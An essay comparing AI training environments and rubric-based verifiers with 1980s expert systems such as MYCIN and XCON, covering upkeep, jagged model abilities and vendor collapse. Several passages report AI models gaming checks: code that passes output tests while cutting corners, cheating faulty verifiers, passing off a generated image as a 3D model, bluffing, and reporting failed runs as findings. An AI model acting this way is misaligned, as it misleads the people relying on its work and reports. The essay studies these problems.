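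In one task, the model had to replace the warning messages scattered through a C++ project with calls to a single new function. When a message ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, so the code would have passed a test of its output. This was a blocker under the rubric because the code works only while both methods print to the same place, and a later change to the function could split the message. An experienced programmer might feel uneasy about such code on sight, but the maintainers had to turn that unease into a written criterion. A colleague who didn't expect the function to change might call the rejection a false failure.

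Each rubric's author tested it by trying to get a passing score with bad work, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The author then wrote a valid solution unlike the reference one, to see whether the rubric would wrongly reject it, and four more solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%. Lu and colleagues found rubrics much harder to debug than tests, because two working solutions can earn different scores and someone has to judge whether the better one scored higher. This ordering would be critical in training, since GRPO learns only from differences in score. The effort seems to have worked, as FrontierCode's false-pass rate was 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, a leading coding benchmark.

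But it took a great deal of effort. PUFF's engineers needed less than 50 hours with their specialist to produce a working rule base for lung disease, and a maintainer spends about as long on a single FrontierCode task. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 a task, 40 hours of work would pay $5 to $50 an hour before the vendor's cut, so ordinary purchased tasks can't be getting this much care. They arguably need more, because a model in training has far more chances to find a gap in the checks than an author who spends an afternoon looking for ways to cheat.

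Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, raised the standard again, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of its criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in neighboring code that the instructions don't mention. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model at launch, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. The Chinese model Kimi K3 fell much further, from 44.2% to 17.7%. Because the tasks changed along with the criteria, these falls don't show how much the older rubrics missed. The share of Opus 5.5's solutions that clear every blocker, and that a maintainer might therefore merge, is probably somewhat higher than 45.5%, because such solutions can still lose points for style.

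In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted. Cognition explains that its reviews often found subtle cases that the original code handled badly. One automated review found a security hole. The project's maintainers had accepted that code during their normal work, so even experts don't always recognize a bad result.

### Open-ended work

Some work has no agreed way to check it, or none that takes less time than the work itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers.

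METR's results from November 2026 suggest the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that in an updated set of tests, models kept improving exponentially at some tasks but remained weaker at work that called for judgment. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

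That last result matters for rubrics because a model usually applies them. If models are worse than people at telling a good argument from a bad one, a reward that depends on their judgment will be noisy in the kind of work where no test is available. A detailed rubric helps by breaking the judgment into smaller questions, such as whether a memo mentions the deadline, but an expert has to supply those questions.

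This is roughly what Wei's law predicts, and it is fairly good evidence that verification has held back progress in open-ended work, but weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Reviewers reject plenty of papers by human researchers too, and a single round of rejections can't show a trend. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models, which would be a better test. Developers may also have put less effort into open-ended work so far because verifiable tasks were easier to build.

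### When checking is cheaper

Checking saves experts the most work when the right answer already exists, as with a bug that somebody has fixed or a sum with a known total. The expert may then have little to do beyond making sure that the tests accept other good answers, although the SWE-bench Verified audit shows that this is more work than it sounds.

For a computer order, a verifier requires nearly as much knowledge as an expert system would, but the vendor can reuse it. Once the constraints are written, a program can generate new orders at random and the same verifier can score them all, so the expert's work serves any number of tasks. Chip layouts and delivery schedules would work in much the same way, as long as someone keeps the constraints complete.

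Checking is least efficient for professional writing. A lawyer's rubric for a memo about one lease takes the same sort of interviewing as an expert system's rules. But a MYCIN rule applied to every patient who met its conditions, whereas each new lease needs another rubric. The lawyer's time is therefore well spent only if training on the first memo also improves the model's work on leases without a rubric.

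## Do training environments need the upkeep that XCON's rules did?

A verifier for computer orders is correct only as long as the catalogue stays the same. When the manufacturer brings out a new circuit board, someone has to enter its power draw and the slots it fits, then check whether it makes any older entries wrong. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) did this sort of work throughout the 1980s for XCON, the expert system that configured its computers. Although XCON was a commercial success, DEC's engineers had to change about half of its rules every year.

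### How XCON configured a computer

DEC let customers choose from a long list of parts, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. An order might leave out a cable, or include more disk drives than its controllers could run. DEC's technical editors caught these problems and drew the diagrams that technicians followed on the factory floor. DEC had tried several times to automate the job with ordinary programs and failed. In December 1978 it turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote a program called R1.

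XCON worked forwards from the customer's order, a method called forward chaining, whereas MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion. McDermott (1980) explains in *R1* that the program kept a description of the parts and the partly configured machine in working memory. On each cycle, it found all the rules whose conditions matched that description, chose one and carried out its action. The action changed the description, so different rules matched on the next cycle.

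For example, one general rule installed a module's power supply if the module was in the cabinet, there was room for the supply and one was available. A second rule had the same conditions but also required that the module be a unibus adaptor (a board through which peripheral devices connect) and that a regulator called the H7101 be available. It installed the supply and the regulator together. When both rules matched, the program ran the more specific one. If the order had no regulator left, a third rule added one, and then the second could run. An engineer could therefore add an exception without editing the general rule.

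On 20 sample orders averaging 88 parts each, the program needed about 1,050 cycles and two and a half minutes of computer time per order. About a third of the rules ran on every order, and another third ran on none. Many of the unused rules were for unusual combinations of parts, which DEC would eventually have to build for a customer.

### Accuracy

In late 1979 DEC had six experts check XCON's work on 50 orders, at about an hour per order. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and judged the program ready to replace human configurers. McDermott's 1980 report says experts then examined more than 300 other configurations and rejected nine.

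XCON did worse in the factories. McDermott's 1981 history, *The Formative Years*, records that staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders between May and December 1980. The problems fell fairly evenly into five groups. Two, input mistakes and confusion by the person reporting, weren't XCON's fault. The other three were wrong data about a part, wrong rules and missing rules, so XCON was probably at fault on roughly a quarter of orders. DEC had expected it to get at least 90% right. McDermott's explanation was that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, which also means that the 50-order test was much too small to show how it would perform.

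XCON did improve. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

### Counting the rules

Published rule counts for XCON range from a few hundred to more than 10,000, mostly because they come from different years. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit) gives a DEC engineer's view and grew out of a 1983 talk. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune* takes its later counts from a 1984 retrospective by McDermott and DEC's Judith Bachant. The 1987 count comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

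| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | about 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | McDermott |
| around 1981 | about 1,000 | Polit |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| probably 1983 | 2,500 | Polit |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

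By 1989 the total was 10,129.

A rule count is a poor measure of what a program can do. The 1980 rewrite added some abilities but removed a third of the rules, because McDermott's team found that many were redundant or could be merged into more general rules. The count then grew by about 350 in six months. Only about 100 of the new rules supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 gave the program three new abilities, two of them unplanned.

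One of the unplanned abilities came from a complaint about something XCON did correctly. When an order lacked a part, the program added it. But the factory preferred to assemble what it could while someone asked the customer about the rest, so it couldn't use XCON's diagrams for about a fifth of its orders. McDermott's team changed the program to configure each of those orders a second time, leaving out the parts that depended on something missing.

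In 1980 DEC set up a group of 12 to look after XCON. Five people maintained and extended the rules, three collected data on parts, three worked out how factories and other departments would use the program, and one managed the group. The rule maintainers needed about three months to learn the programming language. DEC later started training more of them, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

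### Why old rules had to change

Soloway and colleagues report that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year. They considered its performance satisfactory but found it increasingly difficult to modify. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993), Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues at AT&T, citing Bachant, put the yearly change in XCON's product knowledge at 40–50%. They saw rates approaching that for some of their own telephone equipment. Timing bothered them most, because a configuration program has to be ready when a product goes on sale, and the program's engineers don't set that date.

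A new product could make an old rule wrong. One of XCON's rules set aside every memory controller after the second, because the VAX-11/780, the first computer XCON configured, could take only two. If DEC had released a machine that took four, an engineer would have had to limit the old rule to the 780 and write another for the new machine. DEC faced this kind of problem in October 1980, when two engineers extended XCON to the VAX-11/750. Much of the existing knowledge still applied, but a number of the constraints were significantly different.

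Adding a rule could also change the effect of an old one that nobody had edited. Because the program applied specific rules over general ones, an overly broad exception for a new regulator could override an older rule where the older rule was still correct.

McDermott saw little of this at first. In 1980 he wrote that harmful side effects were rare because most rules responded to what was present in a situation, not what was missing. When a change did cause trouble, it usually affected only one stage of the job, and a typical stage had about eight rules. Two of the three new abilities added that year required almost no changes to existing rules. So XCON's later size and the number of computer models it had to cover probably contributed a lot to the 50% figure. The figure may also include rules that engineers only tidied up.

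DEC responded by starting to write XCON's successor in RIME, a new rule language. The product range had become too complex for one person to maintain, and Wright and colleagues report that the DEC team divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialize. AT&T's engineers chose a language that detected many contradictions automatically, and they kept their product knowledge in one place. Both approaches make changes easier and safer, but neither does much to reduce their number, which depends mainly on how often the company alters its products.

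### A stock that stops growing

Suppose a company has *S* usable rules and writes *b* new ones a year, while a fraction *d* of its existing rules goes stale each year. Next year it will have (1 − *d*)*S* + *b* usable rules. The number of usable rules stops growing when the losses, *dS*, equal the additions, *b*, at *S* = *b*/*d*.

If the company adds 1,000 new rules a year and half its existing rules go stale each year, it has 1,000 usable rules after one year, 1,500 after two, 1,750 after three and 1,875 after four, and it never gets past 2,000. It can double that ceiling by building rules twice as fast or by halving the rate at which they go stale. The ceiling is a year's output multiplied by the average life of a rule, which is 1/*d* years.

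XCON kept growing because DEC kept putting more work into it. At 6,200 rules, changing half of them each year means revising 3,100, or about 12 every working day. Between November 1983 and 1987, the program gained about 800 rules a year. If half the existing rules changed annually throughout, the engineers revised about three old rules for every one they added. That ratio somewhat overstates the burden of upkeep, because correcting a number in a rule takes much less work than writing a new rule.

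### How environments go stale

A training environment can lose its usefulness in three main ways: the software it copies changes, models find a way to cheat, or its tasks become too easy.

A replica of Slack becomes less accurate whenever Slack redesigns a menu. This does less harm than an outdated rule did in XCON, because the replica still runs and its tasks still have right answers. A bug-fixing task goes out of date even more slowly, because the vendor can save a snapshot of the repository and its tests. The bug can still be fixed and tested in that snapshot, although programmers may have stopped using some of the surrounding libraries.

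Some replicas are inaccurate from the start. A researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that vendors have a model write the replica with little checking. The researcher said that many environments are useless as a result. Other developers work directly with software companies, which know their own products' unusual cases best. These companies could also warn a developer before a redesign, which is the kind of early notice AT&T's engineers wanted from their product designers.

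Cheating causes a different kind of loss because it can get worse even when the environment doesn't change. A new model may find a flaw in a verifier that was good enough for last year's model. The vendor can often fix the verifier and reuse the task, and a model may be able to do the repair, but someone first has to notice that the high scores come from cheating.

Tasks also stop being useful once a model has learned them. Barber and Denain's interviewees described dropping a task at a pass rate of about 70%, well before the model stops learning from it. At that rate, two attempts at the task have different outcomes 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), which still gives GRPO plenty of differences to learn from. The maximum is 50%, and the figure for a task with a 2% pass rate is only 4%. The developer drops the task because the computing time is better used on something the model can't yet do.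 One interviewee suggested having replacements ready by including some tasks that the model always fails at first, since these become learnable as it improves.

Developers publish very little about how fast any of this happens, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that in one year software changes spoil 20% of tasks, cheating spoils 10% and 40% become too easy. If the three are independent, about 43% of tasks (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6) are still usable after a year. If a developer buys 1,000 tasks a year, its stock of usable tasks would level off at about 1,760.

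Public benchmarks give a rough idea of how quickly environments actually lose their value. SWE-bench Verified was useful for about 18 months, and Cognition replaced FrontierCode with a harder version within a year. If purchased environments also lasted 18 months on average, spending $1 billion a year would eventually maintain about $1.5 billion worth of them, or around 2,500 packages, each with a Slack-like replica and 300 tasks. But a benchmark can lose its value just because its answers leak onto the web, which is less of a problem for a private environment.

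### The skill can outlast the environment

XCON needed its rules every time it configured an order. If an engineer had deleted the rule about H7101 regulators, the next order for a unibus adaptor could have gone out without a regulator. A model uses an environment only during training and stores what it learns in its weights, so the developer can delete the environment afterward without affecting the model.

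The stock model therefore has to count skills separately from tasks. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 tasks a year, half of its tasks go out of use each year, and each task teaches the model one small skill. The usable tasks level off at 2,000. If the model loses only a tenth of its skills each year, its skills level off at 10,000. A developer's collection of environments could therefore stay the same size for years while its model kept learning to do more. An expert system needs no separate count of skills, because it loses an ability when the rule for it is removed.

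A task retired at a 70% pass rate has already provided most of its training value, whereas DEC got nothing further from a rule once it was out of date. Counting both as losses would make the upkeep of environments look much worse than it is.

### When the skill doesn't last

Developers periodically train a new base model from scratch, and it doesn't inherit the skills that reinforcement learning built into its predecessor's weights. To teach those skills again, they can rerun the old environments if they still work. They can also train the new model to imitate saved records of successful attempts, a use of environments that Barber and Denain list as current. Imitation needs only one good attempt per task and no verifier, so the records remain useful after the environment breaks. The new model may not need training on many of the old tasks anyway, if it can already do them.

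Training on new tasks can weaken a model's old skills even when the base model stays the same, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A developer who wants to detect this has to keep and maintain some retired tasks as tests, though that is much less work than maintaining all the old tasks. One employee of an environment start-up said that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

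The bad habits a model learns also remain after the environment is gone, so in this respect a faulty environment is harder to fix than a faulty rule. When DEC's engineers corrected a rule, the fault disappeared from the next order. If a model has learned to cheat because of a faulty verifier, the developer has to train the habit out of the weights even after deleting the environment.

A skill can also become wrong because the world has changed. If DEC redesigns a circuit board, a model that has memorized how much power the board draws will make mistakes, while one that has learned to look the figure up in the current catalogue won't, as long as the catalogue is correct. McDermott similarly kept XCON's descriptions of parts in a database outside the rules. This made updates easier, but DEC's staff still had to do them. KubeDojo reports that by November 1983 they were maintaining about 5,500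 descriptions as well as 3,300 rules.

Environment builders can reduce their upkeep in the same way, by rewarding a model for finding current information instead of remembering it. But the verifier still has to contain the right answer. A vendor that sells tasks about configuring the latest computers has to find out every year which boards the new cabinets accept. If the products change as fast as DEC's did, that could mean revising half of the verifier's constraints each time. A developer that only wants the model to get better at fitting parts together can avoid this expense by continuing to train on last year's catalogue.

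## Are models uneven in the way expert systems were brittle?

When XCON had a wrong rule, factory staff usually noticed and DEC's engineers corrected it. Cases no engineer had anticipated were harder to deal with, because an expert system often gave a confident answer anyway. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called such programs brittle in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually didn't recognize their own limitations. Language models have improved much more on the first problem than on the second.

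### The cholera patient

If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably have killed the bacteria, but cholera drains the body of fluid so quickly that the patient would most likely have died first.

MYCIN's rules could refer to bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but not to illness or death, so no rule could account for a patient dying before a drug worked. The certainty factors didn't help, because they measured how strongly the evidence pointed to a particular organism, and in this case the doctor had already named the organism.

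MYCIN was safer with bacteria that weren't in its rule base. The program was finished before scientists understood Legionnaires' disease, and when a doctor entered a new bacterium, it returned "unrecognized response". The danger came when a rule matched a case it didn't fit. Douglas Lenat liked to illustrate this with a skin-disease program that diagnosed measles from a description of a rusty car. In another of his examples, a loan program approved a teenager who claimed to have held the same job for twenty years. The rules worked as written, but nobody had thought to add that a patient must be alive, or that a person can't have held a job for longer than they have been alive.

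Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that, to cope with the unexpected, a program must also be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with specific facts from distant fields. Expert systems could do neither, which is why Lenat started Cyc.

### Puzzle games without instructions

Current language models have plenty of general knowledge, and almost any of them would tell the doctor to replace the cholera patient's fluids. But a model can be very strong at one task and unexpectedly weak at another that looks no harder to people. Researchers call this pattern jagged abilities. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in math, yet it scored 7.8% on a set of simple puzzle games.

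The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026. A player gets no instructions and has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. Frontier models scored under 1% at launch. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

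Some of the weakness came from the test software, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored about 48%.

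ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and in the adapted setup, it uses the developer's own system for preserving reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

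By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. It did so in the adapted setup. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher in the standard setup, at 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

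The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that every customer can use but rules out software built for the benchmark. By that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is a fair measure of how well it works out an unfamiliar game. Its 70.3% suggests that it is worse at deciding what to write down for later. GPT-6 Astra's results support this interpretation, since its adapted scores stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% however much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, while its standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

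### Freelance projects

The puzzle games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike a lot of paid work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects.

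The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Fable 5.2. The rise partly reflects better software around the models. In the July tests, for example, the Center gave each agent a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project.

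In one of the Center's July examples, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. Its animated advertisement and floor plan also fell short of what a client would accept. Models still could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly. Yet they finished some coding and digital art work in minutes that would take a person hours. Across the index, projects that took people longer were no harder for the models.

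Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on the organization's regular tasks by the standards it applies to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgment or learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many of Epoch's graphics to learn from. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the newer models, and they didn't meet the employee standard either.

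### Why abilities are jagged

One proposed cause of models' unevenness is that developers have bought far more coding environments than, say, music environments, so models have had more practice at coding. The other is uneven verifiability, as Wei's law would predict. Gary Marcus relies on the second explanation in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where he expected the model to do best in verifiable domains and to have many problems with open-ended work.

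Verifiability can't explain all of the unevenness in what models do well. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on Epoch's software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A computer can check answers in both subjects, so the difference more likely comes from what each company trained on. Music transcription is also fairly easy to check, because a program can compare the transcription with the original score. Digital art is hard to check, yet models do it well.

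But verifiability probably does explain much of the trouble with freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched theirs. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had passed 6.25%, so at least about 65% of its passes were false. A developer using it as a verifier would mostly reward bad work. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom as a rendering of its 3D model. The picture came from an image generator, and the actual model was crude and untextured. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and current agents are weak at operating the software needed to do that.

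Some gaps come from an agent's tools. The Center's agents use graphical applications by taking a screenshot, clicking or typing, and taking another screenshot, which is a poor way to play a real-time game even if the model understands the game well.

### How sharply performance drops

An expert system's performance could collapse just outside its field. MYCIN matched specialists on infections but could not help with dehydration. A model's failures are usually less complete. Work that meets 65% of Epoch's requirements contains a lot that a person could keep, although Epoch would still have sent every one of those tasks back.

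Because a client accepts or rejects a whole project, pass rates can make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability *p*, so it meets all 20 with probability *p*^20. That is about 2.4% at *p* = 0.83 and about 41% at *p* = 0.957. So an improvement from 83% to 96% on individual requirements could produce the whole rise on the Remote Labor Index. Real errors don't accumulate this neatly, since longer projects presumably have more requirements but don't fail more often. But the example shows that a model can almost always fail at a kind of work and still be close to competent at it.

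A model's performance can also drop sharply in situations that are hard to predict. GPT-6 Astra lost 37 points on the same kind of games when it had to rely on its own notes. MYCIN's builders could look through its rules and see that none dealt with fluids, but no one can inspect a model's weights and list the projects it will get wrong.

### Whether the system signals doubt

McCarthy asked specialists whether someone could sell MYCIN on cassette to doctors with home computers. Some thought so, as long as someone kept it up to date. Others considered it far from usable because it had no way to detect its own limitations. McCarthy thought the disagreement was partly about whether to trust doctors to read and understand the documentation.

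Models express doubt much more flexibly than MYCIN did, but not reliably. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to devise a business that would make $20,000 in a year. Fable estimated that its plan had a 20% to 40% chance of success. Fable also built a website recreating a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and a later one explained the rhythm and word choice of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but hadn't identified any of them itself.

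In a more serious case from Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Much like MYCIN's cholera advice, the analysis was reasonable if one ignored a fact that made it irrelevant.

Having a second agent review the work is a partial remedy that expert systems lacked. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, so it had a separate agent inspect each project as a demanding client would and send it back for changes, which improved the results. Models evidently have some of the knowledge needed to find their mistakes but don't always use it. A second copy of MYCIN would have had the same rules as the first, so it would have approved the tetracycline.

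### Whether weak areas improve by themselves

MYCIN would have kept giving the same advice about cholera until someone wrote a rule about fluids. Models have improved at many things at once, although it is hard to know which ones their developers targeted. Anyone can play 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so a developer could build similar ones for training. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty, but practice on similar games could also explain this.

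New or obscure tasks are better evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. Mollick gave Fable 5.2 a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys and asked it to make a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. The model read the code of the two applications that control the keyboard, worked out how to read its knob and set its lights, and wrote six games that worked on the first try. These are single successes that someone chose to publicize, so they are weak evidence of how often models succeed at such tasks, and controlled experiments on transfer are a better guide. But no expert system could have done what Fable did even once, unless someone had first written rules for the keyboard.

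### Whether a fix breaks something else

A new rule in an expert system could override an old one that was still correct. Training a model on new tasks can similarly damage its existing skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting, but it is difficult to tell how often this happens in commercial models. SemiAnalysis tested recent models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. This unevenness doesn't show that OpenAI damaged the model's coding by improving something else. Finding that out would require comparing each of the model's skills before and after the training. A rising average on the Remote Labor Index could easily hide a few projects that an older model did better.

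### The same problem?

The argument that models have the same problem as expert systems is that developers fix both by patching the weaknesses they find. When MYCIN failed on a case, its team wrote a rule, and when a model fails at puzzle games, its developer can buy puzzle games to train it on. If most of the progress of 2026 came about this way, models are still weak wherever nobody has looked, and their general knowledge mainly makes those weaknesses harder to see. An expert system that diagnoses a rusty car with measles is obviously wrong, but a plausible report built on a faulty experiment may fool its reader.

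The argument against it is that models now have, at least in part, both abilities Lenat and Feigenbaum asked for. They can fall back on general knowledge and apply what they know about one thing to another, as Fable did with the keyboard. The Remote Labor Index also covers so many kinds of work that a developer is unlikely to have reached 41.3% by training for each project separately, though it could have trained on similar ones.

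The evidence fits the second argument better on McCarthy's complaint that expert systems were hard to extend, but it fits the first better on his complaint that they didn't recognize their limitations. Ordinary purchased environments may do little to fix the latter problem. A verifier that gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else scores an honest "I couldn't do this" the same as a failed bluff. Since a bluff sometimes passes, training on such tasks would favor bluffing. Vendors can write verifiers that give some credit for admitting failure, but the credit has to be small enough that the model keeps trying.

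## Could environment vendors collapse as expert-system vendors did?

XCON was still growing in 1989, after several companies that sold software for building expert systems had gone out of business. Customers could benefit from expert systems even as vendors failed, and the same could happen with training environments.

The expert-systems market consisted of hardware, software tools and services. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. made Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group sold tools called shells, which were reasoning programs to which customers added their own rules. The tool companies, along with consultancies such as Arthur Andersen, also charged to train customers' staff or build systems for them.

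### Boom and bust

Expert-system vendors' revenue grew quickly in the mid-1980s. Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp recalled at a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers at the Computer History Museum that the company's revenue was just over $2 million in 1984 and about $9 million in 1985, and peaked at around $20 million a couple of years later. Inference launched its shell, ART, in 1984 and within months was selling about $1 million a month. Nearly 10,000 people went to the main international AI conference in 1985, about 8,500 of them for the trade show. The British consultancy Butler Cox had called the technology too immature for most uses in 1983, but it later told clients that the technology was ready for serious business use (Butler Cox, 1987).

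Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics did so in 1993. The tool companies declined more slowly. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) describes a shake-out in 1987 and 1988, but estimates that American tool vendors' income, including consulting, still rose from about $88 million in 1988 to $105 million in 1989. Income from mainframe tools doubled to $22 million, while income from cheap PC tools fell from $11 million to $6.5 million.

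Paul Harmon, who edited that newsletter, announced that "the AI winter is over" and expected Aion, the leading seller of mainframe tools, to pass $30 million in sales in 1990. But the market weakened again in the early 1990s. Aion merged with its main rival, and a larger software company later absorbed both, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*. Inference moved into customer-support software, and IntelliCorp turned to services before closing in the early 2000s. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, puts the actual market at about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had predicted.

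### Why the vendors failed

Cheaper computers explain the end of the Lisp machine. By the late 1980s Lisp ran on ordinary workstations, and many companies were building expert systems on PCs without Lisp. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that specialist workstations had made little impact on British business. But in *Why Did Expert Systems Decline?*, another session of the 2018 meeting, Harmon recalled that the markets for PC and mainframe tools faded at about the same time, so hardware can't fully explain the vendors' collapse.

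Customers also learned to do without the vendors. NASA's Johnson Space Center found ART useful but didn't want to keep paying for it, so its programmers wrote CLIPS, a program with the same rule syntax, and gave it away. Inference, the vendor of ART, didn't sue, and built its next product on NASA's code. Feigenbaum, who co-founded both IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, remembered some Oracle employees coming to a tutorial he gave in the mid-1980s. By the afternoon coffee break, they had decided they could put the technique inside their own database software.

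Many pilots never got beyond the research department. Feigenbaum said research groups bought the tools happily, but the departments that ran a company's main computers were afraid of anything new. When he tried to get IntelliCorp's software into everyday use at Shell, a systems manager couldn't believe anyone would want to put Lisp on the company's machine. Customers that did put a system into use then had to maintain it. In 1987, DEC was spending $2.7 million a year to maintain XCON. XCON saved DEC far more than that, but few expert systems were worth as much.

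Government money had made demand look stronger than it was. Federal agencies, alarmed by Japan's Fifth Generation project to develop intelligent computers, bought so much so early that vendors got an "extremely skewed image" of the market, according to Brad Allen, who helped build ART. After trying the tools, many of these early buyers decided that the tools were too expensive or that they could do the work themselves. Cuts in research funding probably mattered less. Brian McCune, a military contractor, recalled that officials debated in 1989 whether to end the Defense Department's AI program, but kept it because one logistics application had saved so much money.

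The pioneers disagreed about which cause mattered most. Harmon thought most companies had never needed expert systems, and pointed out that few had asked for them in the thirty years since. Lenat thought the tools were too hard to use, and said customers typically began by switching off ART's most advanced features. Others blamed poor management, such as at IntelliCorp, which went through five chief executives. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), which draws on more than 20 interviews, also lists inexperienced management, along with confusion over whether the companies were selling products or consulting.

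Academics and venture capitalists started some database companies in the same years as the expert-system vendors, and a few became enormous. McCune's explanation was that databases replaced something every company already had, whereas expert-system tools didn't. That is more convincing than bad management, which would have had to ruin nearly every expert-system vendor at once.

### What the customers kept

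Gill's study tracked the systems themselves, using a telephone survey to follow up on an important subset of those listed in a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems. Between 1987 and 1992, most of these systems fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. If the losses came at a steady rate, about a fifth of the remaining systems were lost each year.

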